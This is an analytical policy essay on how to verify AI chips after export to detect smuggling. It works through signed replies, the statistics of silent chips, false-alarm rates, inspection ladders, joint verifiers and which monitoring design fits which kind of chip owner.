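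A chip that destroys itself when someone opens it is a borderline case of a kill switch, since nobody sends it a command. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure enclosure that works this way and estimates that it would take one to five years to develop. Buyers would probably call it a kill switch anyway, especially after a technician had triggered one by accident. A seal that shows when someone has opened the chip would give an inspector the same information and leave the owner with a working GPU. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A well-equipped state can open and alter individual chips, but doing so to thousands is implausibly expensive, so it may be enough that each attempt leaves evidence.

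A ban on hidden functions rules out devices like the trackers that American agents concealed in server shipments, which worked only as long as the smugglers didn't know about them. It still allows signed replies, because their security depends on a secret key and everything else about them can be public. The verifier can also keep its checks somewhat unpredictable, since an owner who knows exactly how they work may still not know which chip the verifier will question next, or when.

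Letting the owner know about the reports weakens monitoring only a little further, as long as the owner can't refuse them. An owner who knows that reports are due at noon could unplug a chip at 12:01, but sending reports at random times solves this problem. A right to refuse would weaken monitoring far more, as the example below shows.

Keeping data in the country mainly affects the power and temperature readings. These readings can help reveal tampering, since a GPU that suddenly runs hotter under the same load may be a different GPU, but they can also reveal when a laboratory is training a model. The other signals need very little data. A server inside the country can time each chip's reply and check its signature, so a foreign government needs to receive only the result and a count of the chips that didn't answer.

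If a foreign government can't be the only verifier, all five signals are still technically available, but their value depends on how reliably their recipients disclose problems. A ministry that wants its data centres to prosper might delay disclosing that 2,000 GPUs have stopped reporting.

### What silence is worth

Silence is the signal that depends most on the rules around it. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that smugglers have diverted a share *d* of all chips, that every diverted chip is silent, and that a share *h* of the honest chips is silent too. The probability that a silent chip is a diverted one is then

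*P* = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*).

Let *d* be 1%. If every owner has to enrol, honest chips fall silent only because of faults and outages. Suppose that 0.1% of them have been silent for three days. Then

*P* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 91%.

Now make enrolment voluntary, and suppose that 70% of honest owners' chips never enrol. Leaving aside the few that enrol and then break down,

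*P* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.693) ≈ 1.4%.

Out of 100,000 chips, an investigator in the first case has 1,099 silent chips to check, of which 1,000 are diverted. In the second case, the same 1,000 are among more than 70,000 silent chips.

Neither calculation includes a kill switch, and adding one would change the results only if it changed how many owners enrolled. Reber's condition that software be optional therefore hinders smuggling detection much more than his opposition to remote shutdown does.

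Even with a popular voluntary service, a chip's failure to report would be weak evidence of diversion unless nearly everybody joined. If 95% of legitimately held chips were enrolled, about one in six of the chips not reporting would be diverted. Enrolment would have to reach about 99% for a chip that isn't reporting to be as likely diverted as not.

The 91% probability that a silent chip has been diverted is also fragile. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that location checks miss chips in storage. If 2% of legitimate chips are in storage and the verifier can't tell them from chips that should be running, the probability drops to about a third. An enrolment deadline and a list of stored chips would reverse most of that drop. The probability also falls if smuggling is rarer, and if smugglers have taken only 0.1% of the chips, a silent chip under compulsory enrolment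 is as likely to be legitimate as diverted.

The assumption that every diverted chip goes silent is the most generous one. If smugglers kept sending false reports for half of them, perhaps by extracting the keys, about 83% of silent chips would still be diverted ones. The alarm would look almost as reliable as before, but it would miss half the smuggled chips. It would also miss chips that a Chinese company rents in a permitted data centre.

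### What the alarms cost

Honest chips don't fall silent independently of one another. A cut cable or a failed router can silence a whole data centre, so it makes sense to count alarms by site. Suppose, again for illustration, that a scheme covers 200 sites and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance on any day of starting an outage that lasts more than three days. That gives

200 × 0.001 × 365 = 73 site alarms a year,

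or one every five days. This is manageable if most alarms end with a phone call. It would be too many for BIS's ten or so expected recruits if each one meant a flight to Johor.

Counting individual chips would be unworkable without some filtering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU time, or 96 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If each failure set off an alarm, a cluster of that size would have about 35,000 alarms a year.

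Most failed GPUs work again after a restart or a repair. *Near-Term Verification Methods* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would permanently lose about 45 each year. A verifier can use this figure to judge an owner's claim that missing chips broke. If the owner of such a site reported 400 dead GPUs in a year, the verifier would probably ask to see them.

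The number of alarms also depends on the grace period, the time the verifier waits before treating silence as an alarm. Suppose each additional two days halves the number of ongoing outages that don't involve tampering.

| Grace period | False site alarms a year | Average time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | About 146 | 2.5 days |
| 3 days | 73 | 5 days |
| 5 days | About 37 | 10 days |
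| 7 days | About 18 | 20 days |

Extending the grace period from a day to a week cuts false alarms by seven-eighths but gives a smuggler six more days. Even one day would often be too long to stop a shipment, since a smuggler can fly a server from Malaysia to China in an afternoon. The verifier has a better chance of reaching the people and records involved. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through shell companies or distributors in third countries, and that the shell companies then disappear. For reaching those people and records, a week's delay seems tolerable, but a month's is probably too long.

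The grace period could depend on how many chips stop reporting. A verifier could call the same day if an entire site stops, but wait a month before asking about a single GPU. Owners could also announce maintenance in advance, as long as the rules limit how often they do so.

Another weakness of a grace period is that someone could take a chip offline for two days, alter it and reconnect it before the alarm goes off. A signed firmware check when the chip reconnects would catch some alterations, but others would leave the firmware unchanged, and only an inspector checking the seals would have much chance of finding those.

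### A question, then an inspection

Suppose a verifier had a remote off-switch and used it on every chip that had been silent for three days. In the compulsory example, 99 of the 1,099 targeted chips would belong to honest owners. In practice the results would be worse, because the switch would work better on honest owners' chips than on smuggled ones. The command has to reach the chip, and a diverted GPU that a smuggler keeps off the network will never receive it, while an honest data centre will receive it as soon as its engineers repair the cable.

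A lapsing licence would stop a diverted chip without any command, but honest owners would still depend on the issuer staying online.

The deeper difficulty is telling whether a technical mismatch is deliberate. Cankaya's working draft on verification between rival states, *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a software mistake. The arrangement collapses under false accusations if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but it deters nobody if cheats can always blame a malfunction. The draft proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. It doesn't specify the steps.

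1. When the grace period ends, the verifier asks the owner what has happened and when the chips will be back. An owner with a real outage can usually send a repair ticket or a notice from the network operator.
2. When the connection returns, the verifier requests fresh signed replies from the chips that were silent. If it doesn't return, an employee carries a camera through the data centre and follows an auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, which makes a prepared video harder to use.
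3. If doubts remain, an inspector visits, or the verifier asks the owner to send in some of the chips.
4. If chips are missing and the owner can't account for them, the maker refuses further sales and the authorities consider fines or a prosecution.

An inspector needs the chip's signature as much as a remote verifier does. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the indictment alleges that the conspirators set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers could have missed the substitution. *Near-Term Verification Methods* therefore suggests using serial numbers for a first screening and a signed reply from a powered-on chip for confirmation.

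The same paper describes a way to inspect chips without site visits. The verifier picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those GPUs to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip already in China would be hard to produce in time. Data centres swap out broken GPUs anyway, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Nobody currently uses this method for export control. It also seems likely to irritate host governments, though they might mind less if the chips went to one of their own offices.

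Random sampling works well here because the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. If 1% of the chips are missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% for 100 requests and 95% for 300. An inspector who requested signed replies on site from 300 randomly chosen chips would therefore have a good chance of exposing a 1% diversion, even if the owner refused all continuous reporting.

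A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a patient cheat could keep the alarms it sets off within the normal rate of faults, and wait for the verifier to get so used to false alarms that it ignores anomalies. The objection applies to any scheme with false alarms. Inspecting any owner who exceeds a set limit on unexplained faults would cap how much tampering a cheat could hide this way. A few random inspections that don't depend on an alarm would help more, because an owner can't avoid them by keeping its fault rate low.

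### Designs that fit within the limits

Open-source agents are the only available design in wide use, because of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. They address the fear of hidden functions in the agent itself, but they still need signed evidence from the GPU to guard against a dishonest owner.

A chip that sent only signed replies to timed pings would meet more of the objections. This would preserve the signals that matter most for detecting diversion (the identity check, the distance limit and any failure to reply) but lose the health readings. Adding the firmware measurements would restore the integrity check with little loss of privacy. According to Transformer, the H100 demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a country might be able to rent landmarks in existing data centres.

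*Near-Term Verification Methods* warns that whoever controls a landmark can falsify the timing. A landmark that belongs to the inspected company therefore provides very little assurance. Two landmarks in the same city, one controlled by each side, would be better because each side could compare its own measurement with the other's.

Signed replies also depend on Nvidia's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a method that partly avoids this dependence. It identifies a GPU by the pattern of small delays between different parts of the chip, and combines that fingerprint with a timed reply. A proxy machine didn't reproduce the enrolled chip's pattern. The method works on rented GPUs that can't provide the usual attestation, and a foreign verifier could use it without Nvidia's certificates. But the paper claims these results for cooperative owners, so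 they may not hold for smugglers.

#### Host-country and joint verifiers

A verifier in the host country could record each chip's public key on delivery, run the daily checks itself and send the United States only the results. This would keep customer records in the country and give local inspectors the first chance to respond. It would work well if the host government wants to catch smugglers, but the United States couldn't rely on the results if that government were indifferent or sided with the smugglers.

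A joint verifier could reduce this problem by giving each side a copy of every signed reply to check independently. If the host reported that a chip had passed but the American copy showed nothing, the disagreement would be a reason to inspect. The two sides could also choose together which chips to query. Cankaya and colleagues use a "coin-flip protocol" for a similar purpose. Each side commits to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and a computer combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

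Governments should find it much easier to share chips' reports than to share control of the chips. Ansari rates schemes in which several governments must approve a training run as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens if one government fails to respond. With shared reports, if one of two governments fails to respond, the other can keep reading. A joint verifier for exported chips remains a proposal. Chips can sign reports and servers can check them, but no two governments have combined these capabilities.

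#### Logs that stay on site

An owner could also keep the detailed records in the data centre and send out only hashes of them. A hash reveals nothing useful about the records, but an inspector who arrives six months later can use it to check that nobody has rewritten them. If an expected hash didn't arrive, its absence would raise an alarm. An owner can hash a false record as easily as a true one, but can't then change that record without detection, and an inspector can compare it with the machines.

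Cankaya and colleagues go further and would not leave the recording to the owner. They propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, which would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Simple optical splitters would give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The owner would store the traffic and have to produce samples of it on demand in a secure facility. The system is meant to detect undeclared computing, which is much harder than detecting that a chip has moved.

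Nobody has yet built the gateway. Its inventors simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that work at that speed, and stock exchanges already record their network traffic in comparable ways, so it looks like engineers can close the gap. A bigger problem is that an owner could hide information in the small random variations of an AI model's output. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

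An electricity meter outside the owner's control is a cruder source of evidence. If a data centre's agents stop reporting but it still draws its usual 20 megawatts, the chips are probably still there, although a determined owner could use the same power to run something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared computation really ran. A power meter alone can't confirm the second assumption. It could help the verifier decide which alarms to investigate first, but it couldn't resolve them.

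#### Independently audited hardware

None of these designs would reassure a buyer who suspects a hidden circuit in the silicon. That would require someone the buyer trusts to examine the chip's design and manufacture. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends mathematical proofs that the security software behaves correctly under attack, and routine audits against standards modelled on those the US government uses for encryption equipment. These would be valuable for the firmware and the monitoring program, but much less conclusive for the chip itself. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of checking a chip from design to fabrication and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

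Cankaya's draft even recommends that researchers stop giving priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. It notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, are more hopeful and call for a publicly funded, open research programme. The two positions are compatible if audited chips are meant for allies who want reasonable assurance. A Japanese bank might accept a good audit, but China's Ministry of State Security almost certainly wouldn't, and the Pentagon wouldn't accept an audit of a Chinese chip.

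New hardware would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites a further four years, on top of the development time that CNAS estimated, before enough chips have the more ambitious mechanisms. For the GPUs already in data centres, the realistic options are minimal signed replies, shared verification and more inspectors.

### Which design suits which owner

The case for compulsory reporting is currently weakest for American cloud companies. Neither Huizenga's amendment nor Nvidia's requirement covers their chips in the United States, and a large cloud company is easy to find and sue. Voluntary reports and occasional inventory audits should be enough to detect physical diversion, though audits should also examine who owns the smaller companies and who rents from them.

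Compulsory reports are probably acceptable in allied countries if a domestic or European body receives them and the United States gets the results. The available signals would be nearly as good as with an American verifier, because allied governments have their own reasons to stop smuggling.

Foreign neoclouds face the most demanding rules, and many will accept them because they need the chips. The technology is also most likely to be adequate for them. Ansari distinguishes commercial cheats, who mostly look for weaknesses in software, from states with specialised laboratories. The protections on today's best chips can deal with commercial cheats, at least in principle. The gaps in the current requirement are mostly administrative. It has no enrolment deadline or fixed minimum report, and there are too few people to follow up the alarms. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that BIS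 accredit independent auditors to share the work, but no such system exists yet.

Sales to China allow the least monitoring, since compulsory reports to the US government would need Beijing's approval. The loss is smaller than it appears, because a chip licensed for use in China is supposed to be there. Washington would need to know whether an internet company or a military laboratory is using it, and a timed ping can't distinguish two buildings in the same city. For these sales, Washington has to rely mainly on its decision about how many chips to license, rather than on monitoring as it does elsewhere.

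A future agreement between the United States and China to limit some kinds of AI development would change what both governments could accept, because a body from each country would check the other's data centres. American laboratories would then have to accept the kind of foreign scrutiny that their government now wants for others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether the parties can verify them.

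Such an agreement would also need to establish what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, and notes that developers have already released a limited version. Certificates from declared chips would reveal nothing about a secret data centre. Similarly, the IAEA's inspections of declared sites in Iraq missed a clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A treaty would therefore need a reliable count of chips as well as a way to monitor them, and Cankaya's draft leaves that problem to diplomats.

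The ratings below are judgements about what each group could be brought to accept, using the ladder of intrusiveness from the first section.

| Setting | Highest acceptable rung | Signal available | Inspection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US clouds | 2: voluntary reports to the maker | Company inventories and optional health readings; silence means little | Occasional inventory audits, with checks on ownership and customers |
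| Allied clouds | 4: compulsory reports, through a domestic or European verifier | Signed identity, firmware check, distance limit and silence | Local inspectors or accredited auditors, after alarms and by lottery |
| Foreign neoclouds | 4: compulsory reports, available to BIS | The same where the chip supports it, plus missed enrolment deadlines | Prompt visits after unexplained silence, and random checks that include boxed servers |
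| Sales to China | 2 for ordinary companies, 1 (owner-only monitoring) for government and defence users | Whatever the buyer volunteers; silence means nothing | Visits only with Beijing's consent, so licence limits have to do most of the work |
| A future US–China agreement | 4 on both sides, with each state checking the other | Missing or false hashes, failed spot checks and broken seals | Constant physical monitoring of declared sites, joint random inspections and a search for undeclared ones |
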